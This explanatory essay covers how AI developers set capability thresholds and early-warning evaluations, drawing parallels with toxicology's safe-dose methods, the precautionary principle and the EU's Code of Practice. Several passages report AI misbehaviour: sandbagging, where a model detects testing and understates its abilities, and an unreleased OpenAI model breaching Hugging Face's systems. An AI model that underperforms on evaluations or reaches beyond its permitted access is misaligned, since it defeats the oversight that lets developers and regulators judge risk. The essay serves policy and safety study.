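# Measuring AI capabilities before they reach dangerous thresholds

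## What capability thresholds are and why developers test below them

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Most compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety policy, and nine of the policies contained such thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, while OpenAI has a High and a Critical level for each kind of danger.

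Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its policy as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company brings in stricter safeguards. Most of the difficulty is in finding out whether a model has the ability early enough for the safeguards to be useful. Developers use capability evaluations for this, which test what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do or what harm follows. An early-warning evaluation is a capability evaluation meant to show when a model is approaching a threshold.

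The early-warning idea dates to May 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test weaker models for warning signs before training a stronger one. The tests would use tasks of widely varying difficulty, so that developers could track how close models were getting to a dangerous level. Shevlane presented the work on Google DeepMind's website in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), and Anthropic adopted the first version of its policy that September.

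### From a feared harm to a test

Biological weapons are a convenient example because nearly all of the twelve policies cover them. The fear is that someone with little training will release a known disease agent and kill a great many people.

Developers and outside experts begin by writing a threat scenario, a description of how such an attack might happen. The attacker has to obtain the agent, produce enough of it and release it, and may meet obstacles at each stage. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls these obstacles bottlenecks and gives laboratory skill as an example. If experts believe that novices fail mainly because they cannot do the practical laboratory work, then the minimum ability a model needs to make this scenario more likely is the ability to get novices through that work. Google DeepMind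 defines its thresholds the same way, as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path.

The next part of a threshold is a sentence that states the ability. The following two examples define it without numbers. Until February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR quotes, the High level is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats.

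Both definitions rest on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than a similar person achieves without it. Suppose 5 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with ordinary tools and 15 in 100 complete it with the model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a threefold rise. Whether that counts as "significant" depends on things the trial doesn't measure, such as how many people would ever try the procedure. Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021. If evaluators instead compared each model with the previous year's tools, including that year's models, a series of small gains could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold.

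Testing the ability itself would mean having novices make a weapon, so evaluators instead use a harmless proxy task that calls for similar skills. The cheapest proxies are sets of questions. The Frontier Model Forum lists one called LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks in biological research. A far more expensive proxy is a trial in which novices work through a simulation of the attack's main steps, some with the model and some without.

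Each link in this chain is an assumption that could be wrong. A model may answer questions about laboratory work and still be poor at coaching someone through it. Or the experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, in which case even a perfect test of laboratory coaching would measure the wrong thing. Simulating a long stretch of the attack avoids relying on one bottleneck, but it takes time and volunteers. It still misses any scenario that nobody thought of, which Shevlane and colleagues list among the basic limits of the method. Developers also revise the chain as they learn. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the scenario it was worried about.

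### Why a test at the threshold comes too late

Safeguards should already be working when a model reaches a capability threshold. If a developer's only test detects that the model has just reached it, the developer has no time left to build them. Developers therefore need enough lead time, the time between a warning and the crossing of the threshold, to assess the model more closely and build the safeguards.

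Safeguards take months to build. In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for a stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, which its teams were already working on. The plans included classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content, and a long list of security controls. Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025. The work therefore took at least seven months, so a warning with three months of lead time would have come at least four months too late.

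Testing only at release can be too late, because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. Employees use new models to write code, and Shevlane and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that such models might need testing for the ability to insert subtle vulnerabilities. By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as reported in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's policy already required safeguards during development for any model at its Critical level, whatever the plans for release. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and external use.

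Theft is another reason to test early. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. The thief can strip out its safety training, and the developer can't switch the copy off or get it back. The same is true of weights that a company publishes. In the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting risks as spreading irreversibly across borders. Security therefore has to be in place before a model gains a dangerous ability. Even a long lead time may not be enough for a company acting alone to stop the strongest attackers. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

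Developers set an alert threshold below the capability threshold, and a test result that reaches it triggers closer assessment or a response. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. It has to be large enough to cover both the progress models make between rounds of testing and the error in the tests.

### Missed crossings and false alarms

A crossing is missed when a model has the dangerous ability but the evaluators conclude that it doesn't. The developer then releases the model, or uses it internally, without the safeguards that the ability calls for. Shevlane and colleagues warned of such overtrust, in which a reassuring result leads a company to deploy a risky model that it might have handled more carefully with no result at all. In the biological example, the mistake could kill people, and the developer can't correct it if the weights have got out.

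A false alarm does less harm on each occasion than a missed danger, but responding to one can still take up computing power and delay training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, according to the Free Press Journal. Nobody has shown that these measures were a response to a false alarm, but they give an idea of the burden a company takes on whether or not the danger is real. Anthropic called the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards reasonable but doubted that this would remain true at higher levels. A developer that raises the alarm without firm evidence will also struggle to persuade others. Anthropic found that its uncertainty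 about whether models had passed a threshold weakened its case for action by other companies and governments.

A little arithmetic shows why many people think a developer should accept a good number of false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* the loss if it has and nobody acts, and *C* the cost of safeguards that would prevent the loss. Acting is cheaper on average whenever

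*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

If the loss *L* would be a thousand times the cost of the safeguards, they are worthwhile once the probability of a crossing exceeds one in a thousand, so a developer who waits until a crossing looks likely has waited far too long. This calculation simplifies the real decision, because nobody knows *L* precisely, real safeguards reduce the loss without removing it, and a competitor's unprotected model may cause the same harm anyway. Still, waiting for proof would be sensible only if adding safeguards unnecessarily and adding them too late were much closer in severity than they appear to be.

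Lowering the alert threshold makes evaluators less likely to miss a model that has crossed the capability threshold but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Evaluators need a more accurate test to reduce both errors at once.

### Why results are lower bounds

If a model completes a task under proper conditions, it can do the task. Those conditions include keeping the answers out of its training data, since otherwise it may only be remembering them. A model that fails may still be able to do the task. It may have refused because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. It may have lacked a tool, such as the means to run code, or the evaluators may have worded the question badly.

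Elicitation is the effort to make a model show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, further training or computing time. It can greatly change the results. Shevlane and colleagues recount that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that the same model performed significantly better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. Evaluators sometimes leave out even well-known techniques. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked step-by-step prompting or had not taken the best of several attempts, though it thought they were unlikely to have greatly underestimated the model's abilities.

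Repeated attempts can make a model with a low success rate useful to an attacker. If a model succeeds on 2 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. An attacker who can recognise a good answer then has a nearly reliable tool, while an evaluator who tried a handful of times may have seen only failures. Even twenty failures in twenty attempts are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of almost 14 per cent.

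OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in actual use. Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, required tests on versions of a model without the safety training that could hide its abilities. It also counted six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation as grounds for a fresh assessment, even of an old model. A newer reason to doubt test results is that a model may detect that it is being tested and understate its harmful abilities, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues ask for evaluations that still work in such cases, which better prompts alone may not achieve.

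Despite these problems, developers often rely on failed tests. In a rule-out test, they take a model's failure as evidence that it is below a threshold, but do not take its success as proof of danger. They reason that if a task is necessary for causing a harm but much easier than causing the whole harm, a model that fails the task after serious elicitation is probably far below the threshold. This conclusion would be wrong only if the evaluators had badly underestimated the model on an easy task. Some companies instead compare their model with another developer's. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public tests than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below.

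Testing below a threshold works until models start to pass the tests. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but it had no strong argument that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". Slower studies have not resolved the ambiguity, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study is complete.

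### Ability now, ability next, and harm

A capability evaluation gives direct evidence only about what a model can do today, and the result is a lower bound on those capabilities.

Developers can only forecast what their next model will be able to do. Shevlane and colleagues wanted them to study smaller or earlier models and extrapolate, but acknowledged that some abilities appear only at a larger scale, so extrapolating from small models would miss them. Anthropic said in 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, and that it was relying on observation and rough estimates instead. A safety buffer depends on such predictions because it is meant to cover the models that arrive before the next test.

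How much harm would follow is a separate question, and depends on much besides the model. The same laboratory coaching, for example, is less dangerous where companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Bengio and colleagues treat evaluating a system and assessing its downstream effects as separate fields of research. Some thresholds nonetheless combine the two. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale, which no test of a model can measure by itself.

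## How toxicology sets a safe dose below the harmful one

Food and chemical regulators faced a version of the safety-buffer problem decades before AI developers did. They have to decide how much of a pesticide or food additive people can safely take in every day for a lifetime. Because they can't give people increasing doses until someone falls ill, they have relied on animal experiments since the 1950s. They look for a dose that appears harmless to the animals and divide it by a safety factor.

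### From the dose-response curve to a daily limit

A dose-response curve plots the effect of a substance against the amount given. As the dose rises, more animals fall ill, or each animal becomes more seriously ill. For most kinds of harm other than cancer, toxicologists assume there is a threshold dose below which the substance does no harm, because the body can compensate for small injuries. For example, an organ may have many cells that do the same job, and a substance has to destroy a large share of them before the organ begins to fail. The US Environmental Protection Agency's background paper *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) explains this reasoning and the method based on it.

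In a typical experiment, researchers give several groups of animals different daily doses and leave one group untreated as a control. The no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, is the highest dose tested at which they find no statistically or biologically significant increase in harm. EPA gives an invented example in which rats receive 1, 5 or 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day for 90 days. At 25 milligrams the rats gain 20 per cent less weight than the controls and develop enlarged, fatty livers. At 5 milligrams they gain only 2 per cent less, which EPA doesn't count as biologically significant, so the NOAEL is 5 milligrams. Harm might begin anywhere between 5 and 25 milligrams, since the researchers tested no doses in between.

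Regulators then divide the NOAEL by uncertainty factors, usually two factors of 10. The first assumes that humans are up to ten times more susceptible than animals, and the second that susceptible people are up to ten times more so than average people, as *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility* puts it. If a long-term animal study finds a NOAEL of 10 milligrams per kilogram a day, the calculation is

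10 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day,

or 7 milligrams a day for a person who weighs 70 kilograms. EPA calls the result a reference dose.

EPA divides by more factors when the evidence is weaker. It uses another 10 if the study was short, and another 10 if every dose tested caused harm, which leaves no NOAEL to start from. The rat study lasted only 90 days, so EPA applies a third factor of 10, for a total of 1,000. It then reduces this to 800 because each group had 250 animals, an unusually large number. The reference dose is therefore 5 ÷ 800, or about 0.006 milligrams per kilogram a day. EPA considers such figures uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten, and it warns against treating every dose below the limit as free of risk and every dose above it as harmful.

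### Why a weak study can make a substance look safer

A NOAEL depends partly on how many animals the researchers used. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) gives an upper confidence limit of 31 per cent for the true rate of harm when none of the 10 animals in a group shows harm, and 7 per cent when none of 50 does. The same statistical problem arises when an AI model fails every attempt at a task.

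*Benchmark dose (BMD) modeling* (2018), a review article, illustrates how the number of animals tested can change the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). It compares two studies in which a daily dose of 100 mg/kg harms the same fraction of animals. With 10 animals in each group, the difference from the controls isn't statistically significant, so 100 mg/kg may become the NOAEL. With 50 animals in each group, the difference is significant, and the NOAEL drops to 50 mg/kg.

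An example in which one in five treated animals fall ill shows why this happens. In the small study, 2 of the 10 treated animals fall ill and none of the 10 controls do. If the substance were harmless, both sick animals would be in the treated group about 24 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. In the large study, 10 of 50 treated animals fall ill and none of the controls do, a split that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times.

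After division by 100, the daily limit for people from the small study is twice the limit from the large one. A manufacturer that wants a generous limit therefore has a reason not to pay for a larger study. There is also usually some effect at a NOAEL. The EPA cites simulations and reanalyses of past experiments in which the response at the NOAEL averaged about 5 to 20 per cent above the controls, depending on the design. It concludes that a NOAEL reflects a study's limit of detection and "does not represent a biological threshold".

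### The benchmark dose

An alternative, the benchmark dose, dates from 1984. Researchers begin by choosing a small response, often an extra risk of 10 per cent. If *p*(*d*) is the share of animals that develop a condition at dose *d*, and *p*(0) is the share that develop it without the substance, then

extra risk = [*p*(*d*) − *p*(0)] ÷ [1 − *p*(0)].

Extra risk is the proportion of animals that develop the condition because of the dose, among those that would otherwise have stayed healthy. If 20 per cent of untreated animals develop the condition, an extra risk of 10 per cent means that 28 per cent develop it at that dose.

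The researchers then fit a curve to the results from all the doses. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches the chosen response, and it need not be one of the doses they tested. Several curves may fit the same results about equally well, so the European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) recommends averaging across a set of curves and giving more weight to those that fit better.

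Finally, researchers calculate a range of plausible values for the benchmark dose and use the lower end, known as the BMDL. Under EFSA's method, there is a 5 per cent probability that the true benchmark dose is below the BMDL. Regulators divide the BMDL by the same uncertainty factors they would apply to a NOAEL.

Using the lower end of the range changes a company's incentive. A study with few animals produces a wide range and therefore a low BMDL, so other things being equal, a company with poor data gets a stricter limit and can expect a looser one if it pays for a larger study. In the review's illustration, the BMDL is close to 50 milligrams for the small study and higher for the large one, whereas the NOAEL falls from 100 milligrams to 50.

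More and colleagues explain that the calculation starts from a 10 per cent increase in harm because this is the lowest increase that most studies can detect as statistically significant, so researchers don't have to extend the curve far beyond their observations. Ten per cent may still be a lot of harm, so the uncertainty factors have to provide the protection. EPA recommends always reporting the dose for 10 per cent extra risk so that people can compare substances, but says that this is not a default for setting limits. Researchers often choose a lower response where the harm is severe or the data are good enough.

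Chiu (2020) lists EPA, EFSA and the World Health Organization among the bodies that consider the benchmark dose more scientifically valid than the NOAEL. But calculating a benchmark dose requires suitable data. If every dose in a study already produces the maximum effect, no curve can reliably show where the effect began. According to the review, EPA advises getting more data or using the NOAEL instead when responses are high in every group.

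### The dispute over the factor of 100

Neither method removes the need for uncertainty factors, and critics say the usual factors are only conventions. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Lehman and Fitzhugh, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* calls the number "arbitrarily set". An expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies endorsed the factor in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee expected it to cover differences between species, human illnesses, errors in estimating people's intake and the combined action of several chemicals.

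According to EFSA's *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, the explanation of 100 as 10 × 10 came later. If the whole factor is needed to cover differences between species and between people, it leaves no margin for the other items on the committee's list. The factor can also be too large for some substances and too small for others, according to *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty*.

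EPA conceded in 1993 that the original choice "appears to have been rather arbitrary", but said that later analysis of data supported it. Some of its scientists added that exposed populations had shown no widespread harm. That argument has the same weakness as a NOAEL, because it depends on how much harm would have escaped notice. EFSA replaces parts of the 100 with measurements where it has them, as it has done for sulphites and several other food additives, and otherwise keeps the default. For example, *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* considered whether any available information called the factor into question, and found none.

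*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* calls it "a misconception" that the factors are arbitrary, and argues that people should accept whatever precision a subject permits. This is a reasonable defence of approximate factors, but it doesn't show that 10 is the right approximation. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* gives a better answer by describing how to base a default on the differences measured across many chemicals. If scientists are unsure how widely chemicals vary, the factor has to be larger to cover the same proportion of cases.

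A more basic objection is that some substances may have no safe dose. A few molecular events in a single cell might be enough to start a cancer, so EPA assumed in its 1993 paper that any exposure to a carcinogen carries some risk. Regulators accept this for many carcinogens and estimate the risk instead of setting a safe dose. In such cases, EPA by default draws a straight line from the BMDL down to zero extra risk at zero dose. If the extra risk at the BMDL is 10 per cent, a dose 10,000 times smaller has an estimated extra risk of no more than 1 in 100,000.

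For substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, EFSA calculates the margin of exposure, which is the BMDL divided by the amount people take in. The European Union has set binding workplace limits for carcinogens without a threshold, and Högberg and Järnberg estimate the risk that remains at those limits. How much of that risk to accept is a legal and political question, to which the precautionary principle applies.

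### How far capability resembles dose

An AI model's capability is in one respect more like a substance's potency than its dose. A toxicologist tests one substance at several doses, whereas an AI evaluator tests a series of models, each usually more capable than the last. This weakens the analogy in which capability stands for dose, the capability threshold for the point where harm begins, and the alert threshold for the limit set safely below it.

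Toxicologists also test doses high enough to make animals ill, which shows them roughly where the dose-response curve starts to rise. AI evaluators can't do the same for a biological attack. When no dose in an animal study has a significant effect, EFSA's guidance treats the highest dose tested as the NOAEL, which leaves the harmful dose unknown. An evaluator whose models have all failed a biology test is in the same position. For hacking there is some direct evidence, such as the Hugging Face breach, but one incident is not enough to draw a curve.

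Another advantage for toxicologists is that a compound's toxicity stays the same, even if a better study replaces an old one. An AI model can become more useful to an attacker as elicitation improves, and its developer will soon have trained a stronger one. EPA's standard factors cover differences between species and between people, short studies and missing NOAELs, but not a substance that becomes more toxic after the test. A safety buffer for AI has to allow for capabilities that increase after testing, and it has to be larger if progress speeds up or the developer tests less often.

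Dose also has an agreed unit. The EPA noted in 1993 that scientists still had to decide whether to count the amount swallowed, absorbed or reaching an organ, but all of these are quantities of a substance. Dividing 10 milligrams by 100 gives an amount that a laboratory can look for in food. If a score of 60 per cent on a biology test is divided by 100, the result is 0.6 per cent, which is lower than guessing would score on a multiple-choice test and doesn't correspond to a hundredth of the danger. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, comes closer to a unit because it measures tasks by the hours a skilled human needs, but nobody has shown that a model with a hundredth of the time horizon poses a hundredth of the risk.

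An AI evaluator therefore lacks all three advantages, although the lack of observed harm is less complete for hacking than for biology. The evaluator can't borrow the factor of 100, or either of the factors of ten that make it up, but the statistical lesson of the benchmark dose still applies. Suppose a developer sets its alert threshold at a 10 per cent success rate on a task. If its model fails all of 10 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as 31 per cent, by the same calculation as for animals, and the developer should act as if the model had reached the threshold. If the model fails all of 50 attempts, the upper limit falls to 7 per cent and the developer can treat the model as below the threshold. More testing therefore gives the developer more freedom, as a larger animal study does for a manufacturer. However, the calculation accounts only for chance, and poor elicitation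 could hide the model's ability in all 50 attempts.

Toxicology's habit of listing each source of uncertainty separately is also worth copying. A developer could make one allowance for weak elicitation, another for the difference between trial volunteers and real attackers, and a third for progress before the next test. EPA observed that an extra factor for incomplete data gives others an incentive to supply the missing data. An allowance for weak elicitation could create a similar incentive if a developer could reduce it by showing how hard it had tried to elicit the model's capabilities. The size of each allowance would have to come from measurements of AI models, such as how much scores rise with better prompts or from one model to the next.

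## The precautionary principle and the EU's Code of Practice for AI models

A regulator often has to decide whether to allow something before anyone has the measurements a safety factor would need. The best-known legal answer is the precautionary principle, which holds, roughly, that people should be willing to act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) traces the principle to West German environmental policy of the 1970s and finds versions of it in at least fourteen international documents. It entered AI regulation in 2025 through the EU's Code of Practice, which many leading developers have signed.

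### Weak and strong precaution

The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against that threat. Sunstein considers this a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will catch fire. He still thinks it is useful against companies that demand certainty before they accept any regulation.

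In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Their statement covers any threat to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible ones, and doesn't mention cost. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. If the only study of a new pesticide is inconclusive, a regulator may still restrict it under the weak version, whereas under the strong version the manufacturer can't sell it until it has produced a better study.

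Sunstein points out that how demanding this is depends on what the manufacturer has to prove. Nobody can prove that a product will never harm anyone, but a company may be able to show that the risk is below a stated level. He also describes an intermediate version, taken from the law professor Richard Stewart, in which regulators keep an activity some margin below the level where harm is known or predicted. Toxicologists do this when they divide a dose by uncertainty factors.

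### Sunstein's objection and the replies to it

Sunstein argues that the strong version gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. If regulators keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has proved it safe, some patients will die for lack of it. If a country bans nuclear power, it may burn more coal. When the EPA tried to ban asbestos, some likely substitutes were also suspected of causing cancer. Each precaution creates its own risk, so a principle that forbids unproven risks forbids the precaution too.

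He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They fear losing what they have more than they value a possible gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A ban on genetically modified crops looks cautious to someone thinking about ecological damage, but less so to someone thinking about the people whom cheaper and healthier food might save.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the paradox disappears if precautions have to be proportionate. A proportionate precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. A ban on nuclear power fails this test if coal would replace nuclear power and coal's harm is serious enough to trigger the principle, but it might pass if it led to more wind power instead. Among the precautions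 that pass, Steel would choose the one with the lowest cost.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited the principle to a small class of decisions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). In his version, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face unacceptable outcomes from the other options. The outcomes must also be realistic, which rules out invented catastrophes. Gardiner's conditions avoid the paralysis, but they may not resolve many disagreements about AI, because people who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about the gains and would say that the second condition isn't met.

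Sachs (2011) defends the strong version of the precautionary principle, using American chemicals law to show that it isn't just a vague abstraction. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the government to show that a chemical already on sale posed an unreasonable risk, whereas the manufacturer of a new medicine has to provide the evidence. Both systems are workable, and lawmakers choose between them whether or not they mention precaution. This answers the objection that the strong version can't guide anyone, but slow approval still causes deaths.

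In 2000, the European Commission, the EU's executive, took a position close to Steel's. Its guidelines call for precautionary measures proportionate to the chosen level of protection, after examining the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Sunstein calls the guidelines generally quite sensible. He would also match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence leads to more research, somewhat stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to controls. An alert threshold for AI models works similarly, because a result short of the capability threshold leads first to closer assessment.

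### How often precaution has been a false alarm

Even proportionate precaution would be hard to defend if it usually proved unnecessary. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined 88 cases in which critics had alleged needless regulation, and found only four clear false alarms. Irish Environment lists the four as the American response to swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. In about 30 of the other cases, the evidence pointed to a real risk.

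An article published by Cambridge Network objects to the definition of a false alarm. A case counted as one only if regulators had taken preventive action and there was high confidence that the risk was low, which the article calls a subjective judgement. The objection matters because more than 50 of the 88 cases were neither clear false alarms nor clearly real risks. If three quarters of those proved harmless and the rest proved dangerous, there would be about as many false alarms as real dangers.

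The agency concluded that "fear of false positives is misplaced" (quoted by The Nature Institute). Its figures support the narrower claim that people who complain about needless regulation are often wrong about their own examples. The figures don't show how often precautionary regulation in general is mistaken, because the authors started from a list of disputed cases. But even one false alarm for every real danger would be a good record where the harm is many times worse than the precaution.

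### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts with the backing of thirty countries, calls the AI version of this problem the evidence dilemma. AI abilities can improve quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers often have to decide before they have much evidence. Acting early may lead to unnecessary or ineffective measures, while waiting may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm. One way to ease the dilemma is to combine early-warning evaluations with if-then commitments like Anthropic's.

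Some researchers put more weight on gathering evidence first. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should in turn help produce evidence faster. They want governments to act in the meantime, for example by encouraging testing before release and protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith.

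Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather invest in resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage whatever happens. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the defences in email filters and browsers. They also warn that confining powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure. This is Sunstein's objection applied to AI, since the restriction would itself create a new risk.

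*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, responds to calls for a high standard of proof. They note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s also asked governments to wait for better evidence, and that the delay protected the companies' profits. A high standard of proof also favours the risks that are easiest to study. The three researchers therefore want the first AI regulations to produce evidence, for example through registers of models, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

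Bommasani's group and Casper's agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want governments to make companies test and disclose more, and such rules cost little enough to satisfy even the Rio version of the principle. The harder disagreement is over expensive steps, such as delaying a model. Resilience doesn't settle this disagreement, because defences also take time to build and may do little against a harm as fast and irreversible as a new pandemic. Waiting for an incident doesn't settle it either, because the evidence comes too late to prevent that incident. The Hugging Face breach, for example, gave direct evidence of what a model could do to a real company's systems, but only after the attack.

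### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". In July 2025 these were models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which included every frontier model at the time, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Act states the obligations in general terms, and a voluntary code published that month gives the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the code's Safety and Security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

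One of the chapter's opening recitals invokes the precautionary principle by name, particularly for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess because they lack good data. Under this recital, companies should therefore consider where current trends in research and adoption are leading when they identify risks. Another recital provides for measures in proportion to the risk, so the Code combines precaution with proportionality, as the Commission did in 2000.

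The Code is closer to Wingspread on the burden of proof. A company that signs may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must also justify that conclusion in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Sunstein's remark about the burden of proof still applies, because the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and so the burden may not be heavy.

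#### Risk tiers

The criteria consist mainly of risk tiers, which companies have to define in terms of capabilities, though they can add other measures. A tier is therefore much the same as a capability threshold. Companies need tiers for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The tiers have to be measurable, and each danger must have at least one that the model hasn't reached. A company whose model reaches the highest tier therefore has to define a new one.

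To satisfy this duty, a company needs to write a definition that a test could show a model has met, and outline the safeguards it would add at that point. A tier defined as "significant" help to novices arguably isn't measurable until the company specifies what result would count as significant, such as a doubling of the success rate in a trial.

The company then needs evidence of which tiers its model has reached. Its evaluators must elicit the model's capabilities at least as skilfully as the attackers they are worried about could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions. The report to the AI Office includes all the relevant results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each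 evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. A company can do much less for a model that resembles one already judged safe and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks.

#### The safety margin

When a company compares its model with the tiers, it must include a safety margin that accounts for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk and sets no fixed number like toxicology's factor of 100.

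Suppose a company sets a tier at a 60 per cent success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 40 per cent. With the company's previous model, further training after the assessment added 8 points, and better prompts and tools added 10. A margin based on those gains would be 18 points, which would put the new model at 58 per cent, just below the tier. If outside testers had used their own prompts and tools to add 15 points to the previous model's score instead of 10, the margin would be 23 points. That would put the new model at 63 per cent, and the company should treat it as having reached the tier.

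A record of how accurate its past assessments were is probably the best evidence a company could offer for its safety margin. The Code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things a margin can reflect, so a company that has underestimated its models before should leave a wider margin next time. In its report, the company has to give details of the margin and name the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. A company that wrote only that it had applied "a conservative margin" would fall short, since the AI Office couldn't tell what the margin was meant to cover.

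#### Forecasts of the next tier

The least familiar duty is forecasting. For each danger that is divided into tiers, a company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. It has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. An estimate of a 20 per cent chance by March and a 60 per cent chance by September, with reasons, would meet this requirement. After releasing a model, the company has to make its best efforts to collect information relevant to these estimates.

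Under a separate rule, if a company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it has to take measures before going ahead, just as it would if they were unacceptable already. A company may therefore have to act on a forecast while its model is still below the tier, which gives it time to prepare. Companies' yearly reviews of their safety frameworks also have to consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. A shorter period might not leave enough time for safeguards like Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, which took at least seven months.

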